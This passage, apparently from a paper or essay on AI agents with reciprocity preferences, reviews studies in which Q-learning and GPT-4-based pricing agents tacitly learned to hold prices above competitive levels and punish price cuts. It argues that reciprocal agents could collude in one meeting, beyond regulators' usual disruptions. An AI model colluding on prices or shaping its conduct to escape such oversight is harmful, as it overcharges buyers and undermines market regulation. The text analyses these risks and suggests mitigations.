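The problem is worse when stakes are low. Rabin notes that decentralised markets are largely made up of minor transactions, so small departures from self-interest can add up. A pricing agent that sets thousands of prices separately might have only 0.2 at stake in each, well below the limit of θ/2, and could hold back on every item. If it treated the whole catalogue as one decision, the stake would be far above the limit and it would compete.

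Learning algorithms can reach high prices without a preference for kindness. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had simple Q-learning programs compete on price in repeated simulated markets. The programs could not communicate, and each learned only from its own profits, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. The programs had learned a punishment much like the gentler rules that sustain sharing in the repeated wasteful game.

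Language models can do something similar without long training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 soon charged more than the competitive price, and that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how far above it they went. GPT-4o's near-monopoly prices in Lu and colleagues' 2025 experiment fit the same pattern. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* notes more generally that the AI agent and platform infrastructure that improves matching and pricing can also help sellers coordinate tacitly.

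Reciprocity would also make collusion harder to disrupt. The collusion in Calvano and colleagues' markets depended on repeated contact, so a regulator could in principle disrupt it by hiding past prices or shuffling which sellers meet. Reciprocal agents that expect each other to hold back can share a market in a single meeting, without records or threats. The visible types that protect reciprocal agents from exploitation would also make this collusion easier, because a seller's agent could check whether its rival was the kind that holds back.

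A designer can limit the harm by switching the kindness term on only where the players' actions can't harm outsiders, as with a shared server or a queue, and off where the players set prices or submit bids. The agent, or whoever deploys it, must then notice when a third party is being harmed. Switching the term off doesn't make pricing agents safe, because the programs that learned to keep prices high in 2020 were payoff-maximisers.
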